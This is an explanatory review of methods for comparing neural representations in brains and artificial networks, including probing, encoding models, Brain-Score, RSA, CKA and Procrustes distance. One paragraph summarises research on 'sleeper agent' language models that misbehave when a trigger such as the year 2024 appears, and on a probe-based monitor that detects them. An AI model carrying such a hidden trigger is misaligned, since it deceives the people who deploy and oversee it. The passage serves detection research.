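| Picture | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Probe: $h_1 - h_2$ | Output: $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal, black and white | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| No animal, colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
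| Animal, black and white | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Animal, colour | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The difference between the units gives the colour perfectly, but the output depends only on their sum, so colour has no effect on it. Ablating the second unit would change the output to $x_1 + x_2$, which does depend on colour, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the intact network uses colour.

Removing the probe's direction instead of a unit gives the right answer. With $w = (1, -1)$, the projection is

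$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Both animal pictures now give $\tilde{h} = (1.5, 1.5)$. The colour has gone, and the output is still 3.

### Decodable but unused information in real networks

Yanai Elazar and colleagues applied this projection to the language model BERT in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. After one projection, a new probe could often find the same property along another direction, so they repeated the step until no linear probe could decode it. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words. How well a probe could decode a property was a poor guide to how much removing it worsened these predictions.

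In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues addressed the question by controlling the training data. In one test, which Ivanova and colleagues describe, they inserted a property at random into half the inputs of a synthetic dataset. Because the insertion was random, the property was useless for the task, but probes could still decode it.

These two studies weakened the case for treating a successful probe as evidence that the network uses the decoded variable. Amnesic probing can also mislead. Barez and colleagues explain that redundancy can hide an effect, as it can when researchers ablate units, and that performance may also fall because the projection damaged something else that overlapped with the removed direction.

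Researchers can't project a direction out of a human brain, so they look for a link between what they can decode and behaviour. *Decoding the Brain* describes an early attempt by Williams and colleagues in 2007. They reasoned that if people use the shape information in a region, shape should be easier to decode from that region on trials people get right. This was true of a region that responds to objects but not of the early visual cortex, although shape could be decoded from both.

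Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, extended this to maps of the brain. They used two sets of fMRI scans, each from 15 people, one with 92 pictures of objects and the other with 118. They trained a linear classifier on the voxels in a small sphere at each position in the brain, and measured how far each picture's pattern lay from the classifier's boundary. If the brain uses a similar boundary, pictures far from it should be easy to sort, so the researchers checked whether greater distances went with faster responses from 50 other people who sorted the same pictures online.

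| Distinction | Voxels with decodable information | Voxels where distance predicted response time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first set | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate pictures, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, second set | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate pictures, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for other objects |

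For the animate pictures, the link with response time was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. In the second set, the researchers could also decode the animate category from the prefrontal cortex, but they found no link with response time there.

The zero correlations are hard to interpret because the people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task, and because sorting humans from animals involves fewer pictures than sorting animate from inanimate things, which makes a real correlation easier to miss. Grootswagers and colleagues say that a missing correlation doesn't make the information irrelevant, and that a correlation only shows that the information is in a suitable format for the decision. *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex* proposes a stricter standard, under which activity counts as a representation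 only if it captures a distinction and influences later processing.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the decoded information. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave only if the prompt contained a trigger, such as the year 2024. They asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers. Activations' positions along this direction distinguished triggered from normal prompts with an AUROC above 99%, meaning a triggered prompt nearly always scored higher than a normal one. A monitor could use this direction even if the model didn't, because a monitor only has to detect the trigger's effect. These models may have been an easy case, since MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the activations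 for triggered and normal prompts were so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

More recent decoders can be much more powerful than a linear probe. LatentQA fine-tunes a second language model to answer questions in ordinary language about the first model's activations. Such a flexible decoder has the same problem as decoding from the retina. It may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and then work out a plausible answer from the prompt. Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2026 that found this failure to be severe and common.

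### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

A decoder ignores all activity unrelated to its variable. An encoding model has to account for the activity itself. The researcher describes each stimulus $s$ by a list of features $\phi(s)$ and predicts the response $r$ of each neuron or voxel:

$$\hat{r} = w^\top \phi(s) + b, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \hat{r}_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}$$

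The sums run over held-out stimuli, and $R^2$ is the fraction of variance the model explains. The features can be hand-made labels, activations from another network, or features from a sparse autoencoder. There are often thousands of features, many of them correlated, so researchers usually fit the weights with ridge regression.

This makes it possible to compare explanations. Sounds and grammar might both be decodable from a brain region, but if features of sound explain much more of its activity, the region is probably closer to a sound processor. The comparison is only fair between feature sets of similar complexity. Ivanova and colleagues observe that a list of every letter in every word would almost certainly predict activity better than grammatical labels but would explain very little. Encoding models, like decoders, don't show whether the information is used. In the first small network,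 colour explains all the variance of a unit that has no effect.

No model can predict the part of a response that changes at random between repeats. Suppose the repeatable part has variance $\sigma_s^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$. Two repeats will then correlate at

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

If responses to repeats of the same stimulus correlate at $\rho$, a perfect model of the stimulus's effect would correlate with a single repeat at $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is the noise ceiling. For example, if $\rho$ is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8. A model that reaches 0.6 then has a normalised correlation of 0.75 and explains $0.36/0.64$, or about 56%, of the variance that any model of the stimulus could explain. Everything that doesn't repeat counts as noise in this calculation, including the effects of changes in attention or movement, so a model that also uses the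 animal's behaviour could exceed the ceiling.

### Brain-Score and its critics

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that image networks that recognised objects better also tended to better predict the responses of neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues turned such comparisons into a public benchmark, Brain-Score. They fitted a linear regression from a network's activations to recordings from macaque visual areas, measured the correlation between predicted and recorded responses on held-out images, and divided it by the noise ceiling. They averaged this measure, often called linear predictivity, with a score for how closely the network's pattern of recognition errors matched that of primates. Networks that recognised objects more accurately generally scored higher, but the relation weakened among the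 most accurate ones.

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2022 that such scores are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Shape and texture usually vary together in natural photographs, so a network that classifies mainly by texture can predict cells that respond to shape. Bowers and his colleagues want to test networks with the controlled experiments that psychologists use on people, many of which the networks fail. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported that networks whose activity varies along more dimensions tend to predict the visual cortex better. That may be because activity in the cortex is also high-dimensional, but it's hard to rule out that more dimensions simply give the regression more independent signals to combine.

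Linear predictivity is also asymmetric. Suppose a network has three independent features $a$, $b$ and $c$ of equal variance, and a brain area contains only $a$. Regression from the network to the brain area gives $b$ and $c$ zero weight and explains 100% of the area's activity. Regression from the brain area to the network explains only a third of the network's activity. Brain-Score uses only regression from network to brain, so features that the brain lacks don't lower a network's score. Representational similarity analysis, which compares distances between activity patterns, is symmetric.

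### Inside digital twins of the mouse visual cortex

Digital twins, such as the one Walker and colleagues built for mouse neurons, are also encoding models. Researchers now run experiments on twins in place of animals, so it matters whether a twin that predicts well also works like the cortex internally.

In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight twins on the same recordings from the primary visual cortex of three freely moving mice. The twins differed only in the design of the network that processed the video. They then froze each twin and trained linear probes on its hidden activity to read the angle of a striped pattern, the presence of a faint target and the direction of moving dots.

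Designs that predicted neural activity better generally supported better probes. Across the eight designs, prediction correlated with probe performance at 0.88 for the target, 0.79 for angle and 0.69 for motion, though the correlation for motion fell just short of significance. But two designs with similar prediction scores (average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533) and nearly equal probe performance on the target differed on angle. Probes chose the correct angle from eight options 77.6% of the time with the first design and 61.4% with the second. The two designs also differed in how their individual units were tuned.

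Eight designs is a small sample, and a difference between the probes' results doesn't show that either twin uses angle to make its predictions. The stripes were also unlike the natural videos the twins had learned from. Still, the result shows that a prediction score doesn't determine all of a twin's important properties. An experimenter studying how cells respond to angle might get different answers from the two twins.

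Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined a much larger twin that Eric Wang and colleagues published in 2025. Its normalised correlation with recorded responses is near 70%, so by the arithmetic above it accounts for about half the explainable variance. Bertram and colleagues presented the twin with moving stripes, lines and dots and recorded from its units as a physiologist would. The type of stimulus was easiest to decode at the middle, recurrent stage, where units receive feedback from their own earlier activity, and harder at later stages. In the mouse, the type of stimulus could be decoded from both the retina and the cortex.

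As in the cortex, the units in the twin's last stage formed a continuum instead of separate clusters, but too many of them responded only briefly. Just before that stage, the twin built its predictions from many specialised groups of near-identical units, which didn't resemble anything in the animal. Wang's team trained the twin to match the cortex's output, so the training didn't require its inner stages to match the retina or the cortex.

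One group of early units responded strongly to every stimulus, and the retina has no such cells. In an earlier version of the study, *Manifolds and Modules*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025) traced these units to padding, the filler values that the network adds around the edges of an image. When they sampled units only from the centre, the group disappeared.

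## Comparing two systems with representational similarity analysis

No neuron in one brain corresponds exactly to a given neuron in another. A one-to-one match can't exist, because people don't even have the same number of neurons, as *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) points out. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that the hidden units of different artificial networks have no natural correspondence either. Regression, which Brain-Score uses, avoids this problem by predicting each neuron's activity from a weighted mixture of units, but fitting all the weights takes a lot of data.

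Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares activity patterns only within each system, so it needs no matching or fitted weights. A researcher measures the distance between a brain region's responses to pictures of a face and a house, then the distance between a network's responses to the same two pictures. Because both distances concern the same pair of pictures, they can be compared even if one comes from 300 voxels and the other from 4,000 units. *Representational maps in the brain* (Noda, Aschauer and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to psychologists who compared similarities among stimuli with similarities among people's internal representations of them. Shimon Edelman and colleagues first applied it to fMRI in 1998.

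### From activity patterns to a correlation

Suppose the stimuli are pictures of two faces and two houses. Experimenters record two neurons in a brain region, showing each picture many times and averaging the responses to estimate the activity pattern it produces. They also record the responses of three units in a model to the same pictures.

| Stimulus | Brain region | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Face A | (4, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
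| Face B | (5, 1) | (2, 1, 0) |
| House A | (1, 4) | (0, 0, 2) |
| House B | (1, 5) | (0, 1, 2) |

Next they choose a distance. The squared Euclidean distance between the patterns for stimuli $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij} = \sum_k (x_{ik} - x_{jk})^2$$

where $x_{ik}$ is the response of neuron or unit $k$ to stimulus $i$. For face A and house A, this gives $(4-1)^2 + (1-4)^2 = 18$ in the brain region and $2^2 + 0^2 + (-2)^2 = 8$ in the model. The distances for all pairs make up the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). With the stimuli in the order of the table, the region's RDM is

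$$D_{\text{region}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 18 & 25 \\ 1 & 0 & 25 & 32 \\ 18 & 25 & 0 & 1 \\ 25 & 32 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal holds each pattern's distance from itself, which is zero, and the two halves mirror each other, so the matrix contains only six different comparisons. To compare the two RDMs, the researchers rank each system's six distances, giving tied distances their average rank.

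| Pair | Region: distance (rank) | Model: distance (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Face A, face B | 1 (1.5) | 1 (1.5) |
| Face A, house A | 18 (3) | 8 (3.5) |
| Face A, house B | 25 (4.5) | 9 (5.5) |
| Face B, house A | 25 (4.5) | 9 (5.5) |
| Face B, house B | 32 (6) | 8 (3.5) |
| House A, house B | 1 (1.5) | 1 (1.5) |

The correlation between the ranks is Spearman's $\rho$. The mean rank is 3.5. Multiplying the two systems' deviations from it and adding up the products gives 12, and the squared deviations add up to 16.5 for the region and 16 for the model, so

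$$\rho = \frac{12}{\sqrt{16.5 \times 16}} \approx 0.74$$

This means pairs far apart in the brain region tend to be far apart in the model too. It doesn't mean that the model explains 74% of the region's activity, or that any unit resembles any neuron. In both systems, the faces are close together, the houses are close together, and the faces are far from the houses. The main difference is the distance between face B and house B. In the brain region, each of these pictures activates a different neuron especially strongly, so they are the most distant pair. In the model, both activate the middle unit, so they are closer together than face A and house B.

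Four stimuli are too few to conclude anything from this correlation. The usual test shuffles the stimulus labels of one RDM, moving its rows and columns together, and recomputes the correlation each time. Four labels have only 24 orders, which here produce correlations of 0.74, 0 and −0.74, eight times each. Eight orders, including the correct one, therefore give the highest value, so the p-value is 1/3, the lowest possible for these two RDMs. The six distances also aren't independent observations. Each pattern contributes to three of them, so one bad measurement of face B would change half the comparisons.

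*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) sets the minimum for this test at seven stimuli, because six can be ordered in only 720 ways. The accompanying software requires a minimum of 20, which form 190 pairs.

### Choosing a distance

Euclidean distance counts any difference between two patterns, including a difference in overall level. If brightening a picture doubles every neuron's response, the patterns for the original and brightened pictures will be far apart. Many fMRI studies instead use correlation distance, which is $1 - r$, where $r$ is the correlation between the two patterns across voxels. It ignores overall level and scale, so the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are at distance zero.

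Less obviously, correlation distance depends on each neuron's baseline. If one neuron fires 50 extra spikes for every stimulus, the Euclidean distances don't change, but all the patterns now share a large peak and become highly correlated. Correlation distance also needs many neurons or voxels. A correlation across two neurons can only be 1 or −1, so in the example above the region's six distances would all become 0 or 2, and the RDM would show only the difference between faces and houses. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) add in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that correlation distances are harder to relate to how well a decoder could tell two stimuli apart.

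With either measure, noise makes patterns look further apart than they are. If neuron $k$'s estimated response to stimulus $i$ has noise variance $\sigma^2_{ik}$, independent of the noise for other stimuli, then the measured squared distance averages

$$E[\hat d_{ij}] = d_{ij} + \sum_k (\sigma^2_{ik} + \sigma^2_{jk})$$

This matters mainly when some pairs gain more than others, because the ranks can then change. Suppose the noise variance in each of the two neurons is 1 for faces and 4 for houses, perhaps because the animal saw the houses less often. The true distance is 1 both between the two faces and between the two houses, but the measured distances will average 5 for the faces and 17 for the houses. A researcher might conclude that the region distinguishes houses better than faces.

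Cross-validated distances remove this bias. The researcher estimates the difference between two patterns separately in independent runs, then multiplies the estimate from one run by the estimate from another. Noise in different runs is unrelated, so its contributions cancel on average. The true difference between the two faces is (1, 0), but suppose the researcher measures (2, 1) in one run and (1, −1) in the next. Squaring the difference within each run gives distances of 5 and 2. Multiplying across runs gives $2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 1$, the true distance. A single estimate usually differs from the true distance, but the average is correct. If two stimuli evoke the same pattern, the estimates scatter around zero, so some are negative.

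Schütt and colleagues use a version called the crossnobis distance, which also takes the structure of the noise into account. With $N$ runs,

$$\hat d_{ij} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{m} \sum_{n \neq m} (x_{mi} - x_{mj})^\top S^{-1} (x_{ni} - x_{nj})$$

where $x_{mi}$ is the pattern for stimulus $i$ in run $m$ and $S$ is an estimate of the noise covariance. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ reduces the influence of noisy voxels and of noise that several voxels share. In their tests, dividing each channel by its own noise level was always better than no correction, and estimating the shared noise too sometimes helped and never hurt. For spike counts, whose variability grows with the firing rate, they propose a distance based on the Poisson distribution.

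Testing whether the cross-validated distance between two stimuli is above zero is equivalent to testing whether a linear decoder could distinguish them. Nili and colleagues make this link to decoding explicit with a distance called the linear-discriminant t value. They fit a linear classifier to a pair of stimuli in half the data, apply it to the other half, and express the separation as a t statistic. This measure keeps growing as the patterns move further apart, even after decoding accuracy has reached 100%.

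### Comparing the matrices

Researchers must also decide how closely a model's predicted distances should match the measured ones. Rank correlation requires only that they be in the same order. Pearson correlation requires a linear relation between them, and cosine similarity also requires that a predicted distance of zero match a measured distance of zero. For the four pictures, Pearson correlation gives 0.94, while Spearman rank correlation gave 0.74. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation for fMRI because the blood response may distort distances nonlinearly.

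Spearman correlation can overrate a model that predicts many ties. Suppose we delete the model's middle unit. Its distances become 0, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 0, so it no longer distinguishes face A from face B, although the brain region does. Yet its Spearman correlation with the region rises from 0.74 to 0.85. The reduced model can't put the four face–house pairs in the wrong order because it predicts the same distance for all of them, and Spearman's formula penalises such ties too little.

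Kendall's $\tau_A$ counts the pairs of distances that both systems put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, which is 15 here. Both models score $8/15$, or 0.53, so the reduced model gains no advantage. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, Spearman correlation ranked two crude category models significantly above the model that had generated the data, while $\tau_A$ ranked the true model first. Schütt and colleagues now prefer a version of Spearman correlation that breaks ties at random, which is faster to compute than $\tau_A$.

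Even the true model wouldn't reach a correlation of 1 with noisy data, so RSA needs a noise ceiling, as encoding models do. Researchers usually estimate it from the agreement between subjects. For the upper bound, they average all the subjects' RDMs, after converting them to ranks if they are using Spearman, and correlate the average with each subject's RDM. No model could do better, because the average has been fitted to these same subjects, including their noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each subject's RDM with the average of everyone else's. A model below the lower bound is missing something that the subjects have in common. Nili and colleagues advise looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the measurements if it reaches a ceiling far below 1.

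A plain RDM also gives every unit in the model equal weight, which may underrate a model that has the right features in the wrong proportions. With squared Euclidean distances, the weights are easy to adjust because the model's RDM is the sum of its units' RDMs. In the example, each outer unit contributes distances of 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0, and the middle unit contributes 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. Researchers can fit a nonnegative weight for each unit or group of units, provided they test the result on other stimuli and other subjects.

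### Generalising to new people and new stimuli

Shuffling labels tests whether two RDMs are related for the people in the experiment. To make a claim about people in general, researchers correlate the model's RDM with each person's RDM and test whether these correlations are reliably above zero. Nili and colleagues' toolbox does this by default when there are 12 or more subjects.

But a test across subjects treats the stimuli as fixed. Schütt and colleagues simulated what happens when a researcher uses such a test to draw conclusions about pictures in general. They built two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then drew a small sample of the stimuli for each experiment. The test often wrongly favored one model, and the error rate reached 60% with 40 simulated subjects, when it should have been 5%. Adding subjects made the problem worse, because one model will do slightly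 better on any particular set of pictures by luck, and a test with more subjects is more likely to detect this small difference.

The remedy is a bootstrap, in which researchers repeatedly draw new samples of both subjects and stimuli from their own data, with replacement, and record how much the result varies. The simple version of this overestimates the uncertainty. If $\sigma^2_s$, $\sigma^2_c$ and $\sigma^2_n$ are the variances due to subjects, stimuli and noise, resampling subjects alone gives $\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_n$, resampling stimuli alone gives $\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_n$, and resampling both gives $\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_c + 3\sigma^2_n$, which counts the noise three times. Schütt and colleagues combine the three estimates to remove the excess:

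$$2\big[(\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_n) + (\sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_n)\big] - (\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_c + 3\sigma^2_n) = \sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_c + \sigma^2_n$$

In simulated fMRI experiments, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. Some studies don't need to generalise over stimuli because they can include every condition of interest. For example, an experiment on how the motor cortex represents finger movements can include all five fingers.

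A correlation significantly above zero is weak support for a model. Nearly identical pictures tend to evoke similar patterns in any visual system, so even very different systems usually have positively correlated RDMs. In Nili and colleagues' simulation, all but one of the candidate models were significantly related to the data, though several correlations were very small. Schütt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each model with rival models and with the noise ceiling.

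### Human and monkey inferior temporal cortex

Kriegeskorte and colleagues made RSA widely known with a 2008 study of whether monkeys and people represent objects in the same way in the inferior temporal cortex. Both species saw the same 92 images of isolated objects, including human and animal faces, bodies, natural objects such as an eggplant, and artificial objects.

The monkey data came from an earlier experiment in which Roozbeh Kiani and colleagues recorded 674 neurons in two monkeys, one cell at a time, while each image appeared for about 0.1 seconds. The four people lay in an fMRI scanner and saw each image for 0.3 seconds. For each person, the researchers used the 316 voxels in the inferior temporal cortex that responded most strongly to the images in separate runs. So they were comparing spikes from single cells with blood oxygen levels in voxels. They used correlation distance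 to build the RDMs, and averaged the RDMs of the four people.

The 92 images form 4,186 pairs, and the distances for these pairs correlated at 0.49 between the two species. The reported p-value of less than 0.0001 suggests that none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the labels produced a correlation as high. In both species, the largest division was between animate and inanimate objects, and faces and bodies formed separate clusters within the animate group. The researchers had not given the clustering program any of these categories.

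A shared division into categories could have produced the whole correlation, so the researchers also looked at pairs within each category.

| Pairs of images | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both of humans | 0.66 |
| Both of other animals | 0.35 |
| Both faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
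| Both human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Both animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |

Most of the correlations within categories were significant, which shows that the two species share finer distinctions too. The two nonsignificant correlations for faces might mean that the two species represent individual faces differently. Human faces were also further apart in the human cortex than in the monkey cortex. But each of those two correlations was based on only 12 images, so the study could easily have missed a modest correlation. The species agreed least on the eggplant and the back of a person's head, the only two images that the human subjects had described as ambiguous.

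Kriegeskorte and colleagues then compared the inferior temporal cortex with the early visual cortex in the same people. They converted the distances to percentiles, then subtracted the average distance within the animate and inanimate groups from the average distance between the groups. The difference was 36 percentile points in the inferior temporal cortex but only 2 to 7 in the early visual cortex, depending on how many voxels they included. Even so, the two regions' RDMs correlated at 0.38. All the images appeared at the same size and place, so pictures with similar shapes probably evoked similar patterns in both regions. The correlation alone doesn't show the most striking difference between the regions, which is how strongly they separate animate from inanimate images.

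None of the simpler explanations the researchers tested reproduced the categories. They tried the images' colours, blurred versions, silhouettes, a simulation of the first visual area, and a more complex model of intermediate visual processing. A follow-up paper, *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013), found that people also tend to judge two objects as similar if the objects evoke similar patterns in the human inferior temporal cortex. Patterns there predicted the judgements better than those in the early visual cortex, which suggests that the shared geometry is related to how people see objects.

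The match between species is convincing for these images and individuals, especially because the data came from separate experiments with very different instruments. It is less certain for the two species as a whole, because two monkeys and four people are too few to generalise from statistically. Shuffling the labels also doesn't test whether the match would hold for other images.

### Comparing brains with artificial networks

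An artificial network can replace either brain in this procedure. In 2014 Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte tested 37 computational models against the inferior temporal data. A deep network trained on labelled photographs came closest, but it separated the categories less clearly than the brain did. To account fully for the human data, the researchers had to reweight the network's layers and add combinations of its features chosen to separate animate from inanimate objects and faces from other things. So the network contained the necessary information but organised it differently from the cortex.

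RSA can also compare data from different instruments if the stimuli are the same. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* computes RDMs for 24 objects from fMRI, which locates brain activity precisely, from EEG, which times it precisely, and from the layers of an image network. It correlates these RDMs to estimate when and where in the brain a pattern of distances appears, and which network layer it resembles.

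AI researchers often compare networks with each other. *Contrasting action and posture coding with hierarchical deep neural network models* compares each layer of networks trained on signals from muscles with the same layer in untrained versions, to measure how much training changed it. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares many recurrent networks trained on the same tasks and finds that their representations cluster by architecture, so networks that solve the same task can have different geometries. Machine-learning researchers usually use centred kernel alignment rather than RSA for such comparisons.

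### Centred kernel alignment and Procrustes distance

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from similarities instead of distances. First, the researcher subtracts each unit's average activation over the stimuli. The similarity of two stimuli is then the dot product of their patterns. If $X$ contains one system's centred patterns, with a row for each stimulus, all these similarities together form the matrix $K = XX^\top$. The other system's patterns $Y$ give $L = YY^\top$ in the same way. Linear CKA is

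$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes linear CKA as measuring the angle between the two matrices. A value of 1 means the matrices are identical apart from an overall scale. For the brain region and model in the worked example, linear CKA is 0.97.

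RSA and CKA look like different methods, and in practice they usually produce different numbers. But *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes them as closely related, and Alex Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that they are largely the same once RSA includes a centring step. For linear CKA, we can derive this in two lines. The squared Euclidean distance between two patterns is

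$$d_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

Subtracting the row mean and column mean from each entry of the RDM, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix, removes $K_{ii}$ and $K_{jj}$, because $K_{ii}$ is constant along a row and $K_{jj}$ is constant down a column. The rows and columns of $K$ already average zero, so $-2K_{ij}$ remains. The formula for CKA in *MIPIC* (2026) uses a centring matrix that does the same subtraction. The cosine similarity between two RDMs centred in this way therefore equals the linear CKA.

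The region's RDM can be used to check the derivation. Its overall mean is 12.75, and the rows for face A and face B average 11 and 14.5. The centred entry for the two faces is $1 - 11 - 14.5 + 12.75 = -11.75$. After centring, the faces' patterns are (1.25, −1.75) and (2.25, −1.75), and their dot product is 5.875, which is −½ times the centred entry, as the derivation requires. Ordinary RSA with Pearson correlation leaves out the diagonal and subtracts only one overall mean, which is why it gave 0.94. The same eight activity patterns have produced scores of 0.74, 0.94 and 0.97, so a CKA value from one paper can't be meaningfully compared with an RSA value from another. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) reports that the equivalence also holds for nonlinear versions of the two methods.

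Procrustes distance compares the two clouds of points directly. The researcher centres both clouds, scales them to the same total size, and rotates or reflects one to bring it as close as possible to the other:

$$d_P(X, Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert X - YQ \rVert_F$$

Here $Q$ is the rotation or reflection, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared differences. If one system has fewer elements, the researcher adds silent ones until the numbers match. In the example, the distance is 0.24, on a scale from 0 for identical shapes to 1.41 for unrelated ones. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) group Procrustes with regression, because both find an explicit mapping between the units of the two systems, and CKA with RSA, because neither does. Procrustes restricts the mapping much more than regression does, since a rotation or reflection can't stretch some directions and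 shrink others.

That restriction matters for comparing networks. CKA, Procrustes distance and RSA with Euclidean distances all ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but any uneven stretching affects their results. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, ignores every invertible linear transformation, which makes it too permissive for large networks. When two networks each have more units than there are stimuli, some linear transformation can nearly always turn one network's patterns into the other's, so CCA rates them a perfect match even if they are unrelated.

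CKA and Procrustes also differ in how much they emphasise the largest distinctions. In the example, the region and the model both distinguish faces from houses and, much more weakly, A pictures from B pictures. The model's middle unit is more active for B pictures, and the summed activity of the region's two neurons is also higher for them. CKA squares the contribution of each shared direction, so the difference between faces and houses supplies more than 99% of the sum in its numerator, compared with 95% of the corresponding sum for Procrustes. Losing the weaker distinction would therefore barely change a network's CKA score.

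*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) shows the size of this effect in real data. The study measured how closely regions of the human brain matched each other and artificial networks while people looked at scenes. Switching from Pearson to Spearman correlation left the map of the brain almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.99 with the original results. Switching to CKA changed it more, with a correlation of 0.91. CKA raised the scores of a region that responds to objects and lowered those of the early visual cortex, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant dimensions. The overall pattern was similar under all three methods, but a claim about early visual cortex would depend on which one was used.

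In *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter, Williams cites a recent review that found well over 30 similarity measures in use, and he advises neuroscientists to report several. He also recommends measures that are true distances, meaning they are symmetric and two systems close to a third can't be far from each other. Procrustes distance is a true distance, so researchers can use it to place many brains and networks on a single map and look for clusters. He warns against treating a regression score as a measure of similarity, because regression tests whether one system contains enough information to reconstruct the other, while geometric measures test whether both organise their information in the same way.

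Geometry can be interpreted directly in terms of decoding, though. In a separate paper, Williams and co-authors (2024) show that CKA and CCA both measure how well the best linear readouts from two systems agree, averaged over many possible decoding tasks. A high CKA score therefore means decoders trained on the two systems would tend to give similar answers, especially about the distinctions that produce the largest differences in activity.

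## What a similarity score does not show

Two systems can have nearly the same RDM, and so a high RSA score, even if they respond to quite different properties of a picture. Systems that do the same job equally well can also have different RDMs, so a low score does not prove that two systems work differently.

### High scores from different mechanisms

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) begins with an example simple enough to check by hand. Each picture is a point whose two coordinates stand for two features of the picture. One system treats two pictures as similar if their points are close together. The other treats them as similar if their points lie in the same direction from the origin, however far apart they are.

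Suppose one system separates categories by the distance between points and another by their direction from the origin. If birds cluster around (1, 8) and bicycles around (8, 1), the centres are 9.9 apart and their directions differ by 76 degrees. Both systems separate the two categories, so their RDMs correlate highly. If dogs cluster around (1, 1) and airplanes around (8, 8), the centres are still 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction. Only the first system separates them, so the correlation is low. Dujmović and colleagues call the false match for birds and bicycles a mimic effect, and the change in correlation from one set of pictures to another a modulation effect.

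They then produced the mimic effect in real image networks. They trained VGG-16 to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten categories and measured how far apart the categories were in its last convolutional layer. Next they copied the photographs and added one pixel to each, in a position that indicated its category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.9 with the distances between the categories in the first network. A second network, trained on the altered photographs, learned to use only the pixel. It sorted pictures perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it.

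When both networks saw pictures with the pixel, their RSA score was close to the score between two normally trained networks. The researchers also trained networks on pixels whose distances were unrelated to the first network's categories. These networks relied on a pixel in the same way, but their scores were much lower, so the high score came from the layout of the pixels.

The team also used this method with existing recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. They positioned a patch of 5 by 5 pixels to imitate the distances between eight categories in the monkeys' activity. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' activity as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

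In these experiments the researchers copied one system's geometry into the other's stimuli, which is unlikely to happen by accident. In their last experiment they therefore placed the pixels according to the categories instead of the brain data. Pixels for animate things were closer to each other than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were close together. On the 92 images from the 2008 study of monkeys and people, the resulting network matched the human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Placing the pixels at random lowered the score. Many ordinary properties could follow the same hierarchy as the pixels. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble airplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses any one of these properties might match a system that uses another.

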